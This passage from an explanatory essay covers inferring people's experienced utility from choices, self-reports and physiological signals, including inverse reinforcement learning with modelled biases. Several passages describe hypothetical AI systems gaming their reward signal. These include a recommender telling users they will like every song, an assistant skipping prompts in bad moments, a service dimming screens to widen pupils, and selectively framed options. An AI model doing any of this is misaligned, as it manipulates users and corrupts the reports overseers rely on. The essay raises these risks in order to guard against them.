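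On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. If the disagreements came only from careless answers, they should go in both directions about equally often, as they did when students chose between an apple and an orange. In most of the other decisions, the disagreements clearly went one way more often than the other.

| Decision | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
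|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay (patients in a Denver waiting room) | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay (Cornell students) | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career (Cornell students) | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange (Cornell students) | 3% | 2% |

In all seven decisions involving money, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Predicted happiness was the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped explain choice.

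A learner that treated the students' career choices as forecasts of happiness would be wrong for more than a third of them. However, the survey compared P with imagined choices and did not measure real choices or E. Its questions were also about general happiness or life satisfaction rather than the sum of momentary feelings. In the Denver sample, answers about life satisfaction matched choices most closely, with 11% in conflict.

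In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav disputes that people have aims separate from their feelings. He proposes that expected feelings drive all deliberate and impulsive behaviour, though not habits, and that vivid or imminent possibilities have the most influence. On this view, the walker goes to the house because she can imagine the guilt of letting her sister down. She would feel that guilt on the walk and perhaps for days afterwards, so reports taken only at the house would miss what she gains by going. To test this, a researcher could prompt her for reports throughout the week and compare weeks when she helped with weeks when she didn't. If she reported feeling no better overall in the weeks when she helped, she might have overestimated the guilt, or she might care about her sister for reasons unrelated to her own feelings.

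The act of choosing can also create feelings that the outcome alone would not. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who would like to keep a sum of money but feels responsible for dividing it fairly. She would prefer a third party to give her everything. But if she has to choose between dividing the money and letting the third party decide, she still feels responsible, so she divides it equally. A machine that copied her choice would also split the money, although she would not have felt responsible for the machine's decision. The paper proposes using well-being reports to describe the mental states that options produce, and choices to find out which of those states people prefer.

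### Wanting without liking

The walker might also choose an activity because she feels a motivational pull toward it, even if she neither expects to enjoy it nor values it for anything else. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls this pull *wanting* and distinguishes it from *liking*, the pleasure of a reward. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) attributes wanting to a large, widely distributed brain system and liking to a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots".

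Animals can't report pleasure, so researchers need a sign of liking other than how hard an animal works for a reward. Association for Psychological Science's *Delight, Desire, and Dread* explains that babies and rats stick out their tongues at tastes they like. Berridge's colleagues used this sign to study mutant mice with extra dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. The mice pursued a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice did, but their faces showed no more liking when they tasted it.

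*Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, a 2019 paper on heroin and cocaine, matches liking with experienced utility and wanting with decision utility. Wanting only partly matches D, since a promise or a careful plan can also give an option weight. But wanting can raise D without changing anyone's forecast. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) calls the extreme cases "irrational wants". For example, a person with an addiction who sees something associated with the drug may feel a strong urge to take it, even though they know it may not be very pleasant and wish to abstain.

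Similar cues affect ordinary consumption. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* (2022) cites studies in which cues for chocolate sweets led people to eat more of them, and pictures of cigarettes led smokers to smoke more, even after they had had their fill. This fits Berridge's account, but extra consumption doesn't show that people enjoyed the extra sweets less. Researchers would also need ratings of each sweet to show that.

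*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that liking and wanting are normally very closely related, because hunger, for example, makes food both more pleasant and more worth working for. Some apparent differences may arise only because wanting refers to the time before an outcome and liking to the time after it. If a person has an even chance of a drink worth 1, its expected value beforehand is 0.5, but the outcome is worth either 1 or 0. If this view is right, choices are usually a good guide to pleasure, and the exceptions should be most common with drugs and strong cues.

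In the walker's case, a strong want would produce the same forecasts and reports as a promise to her sister. She would predict and then report 5.0 and 6.5, and still choose A. To tell the two apart, a researcher could remove whatever triggers the want, or ask whether she would like help resisting it. Someone keeping a promise would probably refuse the help.

### A reward that choices cannot reveal

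Reports can also be used to value something people never get to choose. Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, had 33 people play a game in a brain scanner. On each round, players picked one of two boxes, or had to take the only one offered, and then steered a cursor past four barriers to reach it. One box gave 50 points on average and the other gave 25. Points became money, but hitting a barrier cost nothing. After every two or three rounds, players rated how happy they were at that moment.

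Players took the better box 86% of the time, so a learner could infer that they wanted points. It could learn nothing about the satisfaction of a clean run, because both boxes were behind barriers. Happiness ratings showed that clean runs mattered too. On a scale up to 100, the ratings averaged 63.8 after the better box and 59.5 after the worse one. They averaged 63.5 after a clean run and 60.0 after a collision. If happiness rises in proportion to points, a clean run was worth about 20 points.

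Chew and colleagues described the ratings with

$$H_t = w_R\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,\text{Reward}_j + w_S\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,\text{Skill}_j + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is how much of an event's influence survives each round. They standardised all the variables, so that each had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The average weights were 0.39 for reward and 0.18 for skilled performance, and $\gamma$ averaged 0.48. A reward one standard deviation above the average therefore raised happiness by 0.39 standard deviations at once, by about 0.19 a round later and by about 0.09 the round after that.

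Standardising the ratings removes each person's offset and scale, but it also removes real differences in how happy people were and how much their feelings varied. The weights therefore show how much skill mattered to a player relative to money, but not whether one player enjoyed the game more than another. The weights are also imprecise for individual players. The model explained 26% of the variation in ratings on average, and players' weights in the first half of the experiment correlated only .35 with their weights in the second half.

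In the brain scans, players whose happiness depended more on skill than on money also tended to show a stronger response to skill than to money in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead (correlation .50). This makes it less likely that the ratings merely reflect what players thought they should say. But activity in this region doesn't by itself distinguish D from E, because researchers have linked it both to the value people assign to options when choosing and to the pleasantness they report.

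### What the body reveals

Bodily signals don't depend on a person's choice of words or numbers, and sensors can record some of them all day. But each signal also responds to things that have little to do with enjoyment.

| Signal | What the sensor records | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | Movements such as smiles and frowns | Politeness, concentration |
| Skin conductance | Small changes in sweating, usually on the hand | Fright, heat |
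| Heart rate | How fast the heart beats | Exercise, stress |
| Pupil size | How wide the pupil opens | Light, mental effort |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, measured at the scalp | Drowsiness, muscle movements |
| Functional brain imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen in parts of the brain | Attention, head movements |

Psychologists often describe feelings by their pleasantness and their *arousal* (how activated or calm a person is). Delight and terror are both high in arousal, while contentment and boredom are not. Skin conductance and heart rate mainly track arousal, so they might be the same when the walker reaches the summit as when she nearly falls on the way up. The effort of the climb would also affect both measures. Facial expressions can distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings more directly, if people aren't hiding or faking their feelings.

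If $v_t$ is arousal, we can write a signal as

$$S_t = d + k\,u_t + m\,v_t + \eta_t,$$

where $d$, $k$ and $m$ are constants and $\eta_t$ covers everything else. A signal is useful for estimating E when $k$ is large compared with $m$ and with the variation in $\eta_t$. If $k$ is zero, no amount of recording will help. Kahneman and colleagues suggest combining several imperfect measures and treating what they have in common as instant utility. If most of the measures are like heart rate, though, what they have in common may be arousal.

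*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG and pupil size with ratings of music. Thirty people listened to ten-second excerpts from songs they had already said they liked or disliked. Before each excerpt, a recommender predicted whether they would like it, and afterwards they rated it from 1 to 9.

Alpha waves, a slow rhythm in the EEG, were weaker during songs that people liked. The relationship was detectable but very small. Ratings were 0.05 to 0.08 points lower for each extra unit of alpha power. Liked and disliked songs differed by an average of 0.13 units, which would predict a rating difference of about 0.01 points.

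Pupil size during the music was harder to interpret. When the recommender had predicted that a listener would dislike a song, the difference in pupil size between liked and disliked songs reversed direction depending on whether the recommender was usually right or usually wrong. A wide pupil could therefore indicate enjoyment in one setting and surprise in another.

### Teaching a machine to read the signal

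To turn a signal into an estimate of feeling, engineers usually train a model to predict people's reports. If the noise in the reports is unrelated to the signal, the best possible prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S] = a + c\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid S].$$

Training on enough data averages out the random noise but leaves the offset, scale and systematic errors in place. If people rated whole episodes from memory and ignored their length, the model would learn to predict M from bodily signals, and its estimates would show the same duration neglect.

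Moon and colleagues call people's own ratings the "gold standard" for this kind of training, and try to reduce the work of collecting them. Their system, PREFAB, uses data from over 120 people who played nine games and rated their own arousal. Its model learns to predict which of two moments was more arousing from the record of play and some facts about the player. It uses the same two-option softmax as a chatbot's reward model, extended to allow ties. Moon and colleagues prefer comparisons because they think people judge changes in their feelings better than absolute levels.

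With PREFAB, a new player then rates only the stretches where arousal seems to change sharply, and the rest is filled in by interpolation. In a study with 25 people, this reduced mental workload and increased their confidence in their ratings compared with rating everything, without lowering the quality of the ratings. Moon and colleagues base the method partly on the peak-end rule. For estimating E, however, each uneventful minute matters as much as a minute at a peak, and PREFAB interpolates the uneventful stretches instead of measuring them. The ratings also measure only arousal, so a high score could mean that a player was thrilled or furious.

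They also describe two systems that used physiological signals to choose when to ask for ratings. One grouped similar patterns in the signals, and the other used a neural network trained on them. For both, ratings from the selected stretches did not differ significantly from ratings of the full recording. This is a more modest use of bodily signals than replacing reports with them, and errors do less damage because the person still says how she felt.

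Signals can also help to check reports. Suppose the walker smiled as often on autumn walks as on spring ones but rated the autumn walks lower. This would suggest that she was using the scale differently, as long as her smiles still related to her feelings in the same way. A model trained to predict her spring ratings from her smiles would be less useful, because it would keep producing numbers on the spring scale.

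### Rewarding a system for moving the signal

An accurate signal can become misleading once a system earns rewards for raising it. Suppose a film service scores each film by a signal $S = u + z$, where $u$ is enjoyment and $z$ is everything else that moves the signal. If $z$ hardly varied among the films used for training, the signal would have tracked enjoyment closely. Later the service chooses between a gentle comedy with $u = 4$ and $z = 0$ and a film full of sudden shocks with $u = 1$ and $z = 5$. It picks the film with shocks, which scores 6, over the comedy, which scores 4. A service that earned rewards for wide pupils could raise its rewards further by dimming the screen, because pupils widen in low light.

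Moon and colleagues describe a fighting game in which models estimate the player's sense of challenge, competence, pleasantness and absorption from the record of play, and the computer-controlled opponent searches for moves predicted to produce the desired feelings. If such a model had learned that people usually enjoy long matches, the opponent could raise the predicted enjoyment by prolonging a match that the player already found tedious.

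Systems can also change self-reports. In the music experiment, telling people they would like a song they disliked raised their rating by 0.55 points, and telling them they would dislike a song they liked lowered it by 0.78. Cheung and colleagues found no sign that the effect of a positive prediction depended on whether the recommender was usually right. A recommender trained to maximise ratings could therefore learn to tell people they will like every song.

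Whether this would be deceptive depends on what the announcement changes. People might enjoy a song more when they expect to like it, in which case E rises too, or they might enjoy it no more but rate it higher. Alpha waves differed between liked and disliked songs but showed no detectable effect of the prediction, which slightly favours the second explanation. With only 30 people and such a weak signal, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

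A system that decides when to ask can raise the average report even more easily. In the earlier example, the walker's average report rose from 6 to 7 because she skipped prompts during bad moments. An assistant rewarded for high reports could produce the same rise by not prompting her when it rained. Its designers can prevent this by having a separate program choose the times at random, and by recording unanswered prompts as missing data rather than leaving them out.

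## Should a learner model forecasting and memory biases explicitly?

Reports of feeling are hard to collect and records of choices are plentiful, so it would be useful for a learner to infer experienced utility (E) from choices by correcting for people's errors. If the walker were known to overestimate every beach holiday by 3 units, the learner could subtract 3. But the size of an error is seldom known beforehand, so the learner has to estimate it from the same choices that the error affects.

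### From feelings to choices and back

The learner first needs a model of how feelings lead to choices. Let $u_t$ be instant utility in minute $t$ of an episode. A simple model of remembered utility (M) is

$$M = \lambda\,\frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_{\text{end}}}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar u,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average over the episode and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the person relies on the peak and end instead of the average. Neither term depends on how long the episode lasted. When she considers repeating the episode, her predicted utility (P) mixes this memory with her present state:

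$$P = (1-\alpha)M + \alpha N.$$

Here $N$ is how good the episode would feel in her present state, and $\alpha$ is the strength of her projection bias. She then chooses by the softmax rule, with $P$ as her decision utility.

Her momentary reports, which have their own offset $a$ and scale $c$, are a second source of evidence. They depend on her instant utility directly, rather than through her memory or forecasts.

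Bayesian inference works backwards through this model. The learner starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every combination of feelings and biases. For each combination, it calculates how probable the observed choices and reports would be, and multiplies the result by the prior:

$$p(u,\lambda,\alpha,b,a,c \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{choices} \mid u,\lambda,\alpha,b)\; p(\text{reports} \mid u,a,c)\; p(u,\lambda,\alpha,b,a,c).$$

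After rescaling, these numbers add up to 1 and form the *posterior*, the learner's updated beliefs about feelings and biases together.

Suppose the walker has done two hour-long walks and is choosing which to repeat. One is steadily pleasant, at 3 per minute. The other is worth 2 per minute for 50 minutes and ends with 10 minutes at a viewpoint. With $b = 1$ and no projection bias, she picks the viewpoint walk 73% of the time. This rate is consistent with her valuing the viewpoint at 4 per minute and remembering walks by their peak and end ($\lambda = 1$), or valuing it at 14 per minute and remembering walks by their average ($\lambda = 0$).

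| | Viewpoint worth 4, peak-end memory | Viewpoint worth 14, average memory |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the viewpoint walk over the steady one | 73% | 73% |
| The same, with the viewpoint halfway | 50% | 73% |
| E of the viewpoint walk (steady walk: 180) | 140 | 240 |

A learner that started with even odds on the two explanations would still have even odds after a thousand of these choices, although the explanations differ on which walk she enjoys more. A few reports from her would help. If her reports are on the same scale as $u$, with a noise standard deviation of 5 points, one report of 5 at the viewpoint raises the probability of the first explanation to 83%, and a second report of 5 raises it to 96%.

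The middle row suggests a way to separate the explanations without reports. If the path reaches the viewpoint halfway, only a walker who remembers by peak and end loses interest. But this test assumes that the view feels equally good wherever it comes. If a view feels better after a long climb, she might prefer it at the end without making any error. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* points out that a learner fitting ratings doesn't have to distinguish these two possibilities, because they pose the same mathematical problem. The distinction does matter for a learner correcting the ratings, which should remove an error of memory but keep a real effect on her feelings.

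The model also requires each episode to have a defined start and end, but Moon and colleagues note that peaks and ends are hard to define in continuous activities made of overlapping events. The model leaves out promises and habits too, so a learner using it would wrongly attribute their influence to feelings or biases.

### Estimating wants and errors together

None of the studies described here fits this whole model, but researchers have spent a decade on simpler versions with other errors. An early example, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), simulates people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. They may be wrong about which restaurants are open, and they multiply the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k = 1$, delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its value, but moving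 a reward from 30 steps away to 31 reduces its value by only about 3%. This discounting can make people abandon their plans. One person sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

The model of Evans and colleagues estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, the data showed the same person eating doughnuts twice and going to the café once. A model that assumes consistent preferences would infer that she prefers doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. That is not much better than even, and it would be higher if the prior assumed less noise in her choices.

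Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar routes. After seeing two earlier visits that suggested a preference for the café, participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. The experiment supports the idea that people allow for bias when they interpret one another, but it can't show that they are right to do so, because the diners were fictional.

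Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gave the diner an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. System 1 values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. System 2 values the doughnut at -1 and the smoothie at 1, but overruling system 1 costs it effort $\psi$ for each unit of reward that system 1 gives up. For an immediate snack, the smoothie is worth $1-\psi$ and the doughnut -1, so she chooses the smoothie only if $\psi$ is at most 2. For a snack tomorrow, system 1 discounts its loss more heavily. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, she chooses the smoothie if

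$$\psi \leq 2 \times \frac{0.99}{0.6} = 3.3.$$

Someone with $\psi = 3$ therefore eats a doughnut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inferred that these simulated diners liked doughnuts, because those who started close to one ate it. It made this mistake even with plenty of data and the correct discount factors. A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts. When the learner's model was wrong about whether system 1 anticipates being overruled later, one version of the error led to the wrong preferences, but the reverse error still gave the correct ranking. All of these results depend on the model's assumption that system 2's reward is what the diner really wants.

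### When a bias is informative

One might expect biased people to be harder to learn from than rational ones, even with a correct model of the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the opposite is often true. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and changed one part of it at a time. Lowering the discount factor produces a short-sighted planner, and inflating the probability of good outcomes produces an optimist. They represented duration neglect by

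$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{r,\,(1-w)r + wV(s')\}\bigr].$$

When $w$ is close to 1, the planner cares about the best moment she can expect to reach and values an hour at that level no more than a minute.

In small simulated environments, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses improved the learner's inferences at some strength, provided that the learner knew the bias. A bias can help by making behavior depend more on the reward. In a driving simulation, a driver with a planning horizon of seven steps merged into traffic in much the same way under all four possible reward functions, so the learner typically gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. With a horizon of three steps, a driver who valued speed highly left the road to overtake, while drivers with the other reward functions merged, and the typical probability rose to about 50%.

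The same research found that learners that left out a bias, treating biased people as rational apart from noise, could do worse than learners that ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed only noise.

These results make a good case for modelling biases, but the people were again simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid, because testing a learner on real people requires knowing what those people want, and researchers can only find that out by making assumptions about which biases affect people's answers.

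### Newer models of attention and foresight

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road that may leave out the ice. The researchers let a standard learner fit the resulting routes by adding a reward for driving on ice, but even its best fit predicted driving that was too erratic and sometimes never reached the destination. This error was visible in the poor fit to the data, unlike errors that leave no trace in choices.

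The researchers' own method then estimated three attentional biases in 1,000 simulated drivers. It recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but a bias to ignore parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually paid attention to parked cars anyway, so the bias had less effect on their behaviour. In more realistic scenes based on recorded traffic, about 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate the biases. But the method was given the true reward function in every test, and Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating rewards and biases together to future work.

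*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) estimates both people's reward function and their foresight, using data from 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. "Foresight" here means how many steps ahead people plan, not how well they predict their feelings. The learner fits one reward function together with several policies, each of which plans to a different depth. It then learns which mixture of depths best predicts what people do in each situation.

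| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 55% | 63% |
| IRL with varying foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

Modelling foresight made predictions more accurate, though copying people's actions directly was better still. Modelling foresight had much less effect on the inferred rewards, which correlated .75 and .86 with those from standard IRL, almost as highly as repeated runs of the same method correlated with one another. A better model of planning therefore doesn't necessarily change the conclusions about what people want. Some estimates of the bias were also unstable. In the overtaking task, estimates of how much each person's foresight changed near other cars were only weakly consistent across training runs.

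A learner may also use the peak-end rule without treating it as a bias. Wang built a learner that uses people's corrections of a robot. It alternates between estimating when the person's valuation peaked and refitting the scores, until both stop changing. It doesn't check whether the person's valuation misrepresents what happened.

### When the model of the bias is wrong

A learner that corrects for the wrong error can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic, but a learner that modelled impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A machine acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student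 can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by having a neural network learn how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible without some assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that people are close to optimal. Learning the planner gave better results than relying on a wrong assumption about how people plan. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss was much larger than the gain. The loss may have been so large because of the limitations of neural networks in 2019. Chan and colleagues likewise attributed the small benefit to the learned planner being brittle.

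Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one about how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. The discouraging result is that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the learner's model can make the inferred reward wrong by more than 70% of the largest possible distance. The proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which real people are unlikely to do.

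The encouraging result requires that choices respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's real policy and the learner's model of it. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies differ, and $c$ measures how strongly the data constrain the reward. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward. In tests with simulated biases and with demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

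However, the theorem limits only the size of the error, so the learner could still rank the options wrongly. Suppose A is worth 1 unit more than B, but habit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A. The person chooses A 82% of the time, but the learner's model, given the true reward, predicts 73%. The divergence is about 0.02. If differences in reward lie between -2.5 and 2.5, $c$ is about 0.045 and the theorem limits the error to about 0.96. The actual error is 0.5, and the learner still correctly ranks A above B. But if B were better by 0.3, the same habit would make A look better by 0.2, and the theorem would still hold. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify the reward when the model is right, which rules out many of the cases in which E can't be detected from the data.

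Whether a mismatch matters depends on its kind as well as its size. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to give necessary and sufficient conditions for the mismatches that each standard choice model can tolerate. Some mismatches don't change the ranking of options. For example, a learner that assumes $b = 1$ when $b$ is really 2 doubles every difference in decision utility but keeps the order. A wrong discount factor can make the learner misjudge how much pleasure an event gives. On the evening account of the trip to the mountain hut, the climb is worth -1, the evening is worth 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the trip is worth 0.8 from home. A learner that knows the reward of the climb but assumes a discount factor of 0.6 would infer that the evening is worth $(0.8+1)/0.6 = 3$.

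The same danger applies to memory. If the walker remembers walks by their average but the learner assumes the peak-end rule, the learner will value the viewpoint at 4 instead of 14 and steer her towards the walk she enjoys less. Researchers still disagree about how much peaks and endings add to the average, so an engineer can't simply look up the value of $\lambda$.

### Errors that nobody can undo

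Even a perfectly known bias may be impossible to reverse. Suppose a treatment causes a constant pain of 8 for either 60 seconds or 600. The peak, end and average are all 8 in both cases, so the patient remembers a pain of 8 whatever the value of $\lambda$. The total pain is 480 in the first case and 4,800 in the second, but a learner cannot tell from the memory alone which one the patient experienced. A Bayesian learner would report whatever its prior assumed about the length of treatments.

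With a clock, the learner could calculate the total pain in this example by multiplying 8 by the number of seconds. This would also work for uneven pain if the patient's memory matched the average exactly. But if she remembers only the peak and the end, a 600-second treatment that she remembers as 8 might have hurt at that level throughout, for a total of 4,800, or only in the first and last seconds, for a total of 16.

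To do better, the learner needs to know what happened during the treatment. Suppose it has records of many dental visits that show which minutes involved drilling. It could estimate how bad a minute of drilling feels from visits in which drilling was the worst or last part, then multiply that estimate by the minutes of drilling in any other visit. The learner in Chan and colleagues' simulations had a similar advantage, because it knew the environment and had to infer only the rewards. The method fails for any kind of moment that is never a peak or an end. An hour of mild boredom in the waiting room could make up a large part of E, but it would affect the patient's choice of dentist only if some visits consisted of nothing else.

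The multiplication also needs a true zero because, as with reports, comparing episodes of different lengths depends on where the neutral point lies. Choices don't reveal that point.

### Is choosing by memory a mistake?

A learner can correct a choice only if it has decided what the choice should have achieved. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) asks what a machine should do for someone who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. The machine could serve his current desire or the one he would have if his beliefs were accurate. IRL doesn't settle which one to serve, because according to de Font-Reaulx it recovers people's preferences and not the more basic rewards those preferences arose from.

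Even the direction of the correction for memory is in dispute. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, quotes a 2018 interview in which Kahneman rejected the aim of his earlier research. Kahneman had come to think that most people don't want to be happy in the sense of feeling good from moment to moment. "They want to be satisfied with their life", he said, and this satisfaction comes from what they remember and the story they tell about it. In 2005 he and the economist Robert Sugden had already compared memory to a photograph album. Someone who wants a good album might sensibly accept many dull or unpleasant hours for a few pictures.

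Mitrouchev goes further, arguing that if M is what matters and people already choose what they remember most fondly, then their ordinary choices are a good guide to their welfare and a learner has no memory bias to correct. He also thinks the evidence of a gap between decision utility and E is weaker than its supporters suggest. One study he cites found that most British households made choices consistent with maximising their reported well-being. He argues that researchers can't call a choice a mistake unless they know what the person would have chosen had she been able to maximise E, and they usually don't know this.

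The cold-water experiment comes close to meeting that demand. Most students who chose the longer trial seem to have misjudged which one hurt more, and people who saw both pain profiles side by side almost always chose the short one. Mitrouchev replies that what matters to a person is her memory, even if it is inaccurate. That is a reasonable defence of someone who knows what she is giving up, such as a traveller who gets up at four in the morning to photograph a sunrise, but a much weaker defence of someone who would change her mind if she learned the facts.

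Serving M as a general rule also has strange consequences. The patient with two toasters remembers nothing, so a machine that optimized only his memories would have no reason to replace the toaster that shocks him. Kahneman's later view does not clearly support improving memories of single episodes either, because satisfaction with one's life depends on things like goals and relationships, and the last three minutes of a colonoscopy may not affect it.

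The two targets differ less if E includes the time people spend remembering. Mitrouchev credits the decision theorist Peter Wakker with a similar point. The longer cold-water trial added about 194 pain-unit-seconds. If having a milder memory later reduced a student's discomfort by one unit for a little over three minutes in total, that would offset the extra pain. Few people would think about cold water for that long, but some patients dread a medical procedure for weeks.

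### Alternatives to correcting the choice

A learner can act before the dispute is settled by assigning probabilities to the possible targets and looking for actions that do well under all of them. Side effects aside, stronger pain relief during a colonoscopy would lower the peak, final and total pain, so it would improve both E and M. Extending the procedure with a few milder minutes improves M but worsens E by adding pain. Observing more choices of the same kind won't reduce the uncertainty about the target, because someone who wants good memories and someone who mistakes her memories for her experiences may choose the same way.

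When the targets conflict, the machine can ask the patient which matters more to her. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that she would put the total pain first and a 40% chance that she would put the memory first, and a wrong decision either way would leave her 1 unit worse off. If it acts on the likelier target, the expected loss is 0.4, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption is a smaller loss to her than that. At 95% certainty the expected loss is only 0.05, and the interruption may be the larger loss.

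A question about someone's preferences has to include the facts that their memory leaves out. The amnesic patient can't say from experience which toaster is better, but he can answer once he knows that one of them gives him shocks. Asking a patient to rate last month's procedure would only produce another measure of M, so it is better to ask whether they would accept three more minutes of mild discomfort in exchange for a less unpleasant memory. Asking suits decisions that are important, infrequent and easy to explain, but the answer may still change between the day before a procedure and the day after.

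If a person forecasts poorly, the machine can try to improve her forecast before she chooses. It could show the walker the reports she made on her last beach holiday, including those from the afternoon she got sunburnt. She can use them to correct her forecast, or ignore them if she has another reason to go. The machine doesn't need to know which applies, which is a considerable advantage over subtracting 3 units from her score for beaches. Simulating the outcome of a purchase, as the hindsight method does for chatbots, could also improve a customer's forecast if she saw the simulation before buying.

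This approach works best for large, slow decisions, such as choosing a house, and it requires good evidence about how the options feel. It also gives the machine influence over people's forecasts. If developers reward it for the choices people make afterwards, it could learn to show only the unpleasant parts of an option, such as sunburn, or only the pleasant ones, such as sunsets.

Sometimes a machine doesn't need a model of people's biases because people learn from experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if someone faces the same options repeatedly and her average regret shrinks towards zero, a machine can do almost as well as she does by predicting that her most recent choice is the best one. But the result assumes that she learns from the true rewards. People who learn from distorted memories may never improve, like those in the noise experiment who kept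 preferring the longer sound throughout ten decisions.

Explicit modelling is most useful when decisions are too small and frequent for the learner to ask about each one, the bias varies in a way the learner can measure, and people agree on what would count as a good result. An online grocer meets these conditions fairly well. Customers order both when hungry and when full, the grocer can compare the two kinds of order, and hardly anyone wants to throw food away. The grocer could estimate how much hunger inflates an order and suggest a smaller one. It should still let the customer see and refuse the suggestion, because she may be ordering more than usual for a dinner party.
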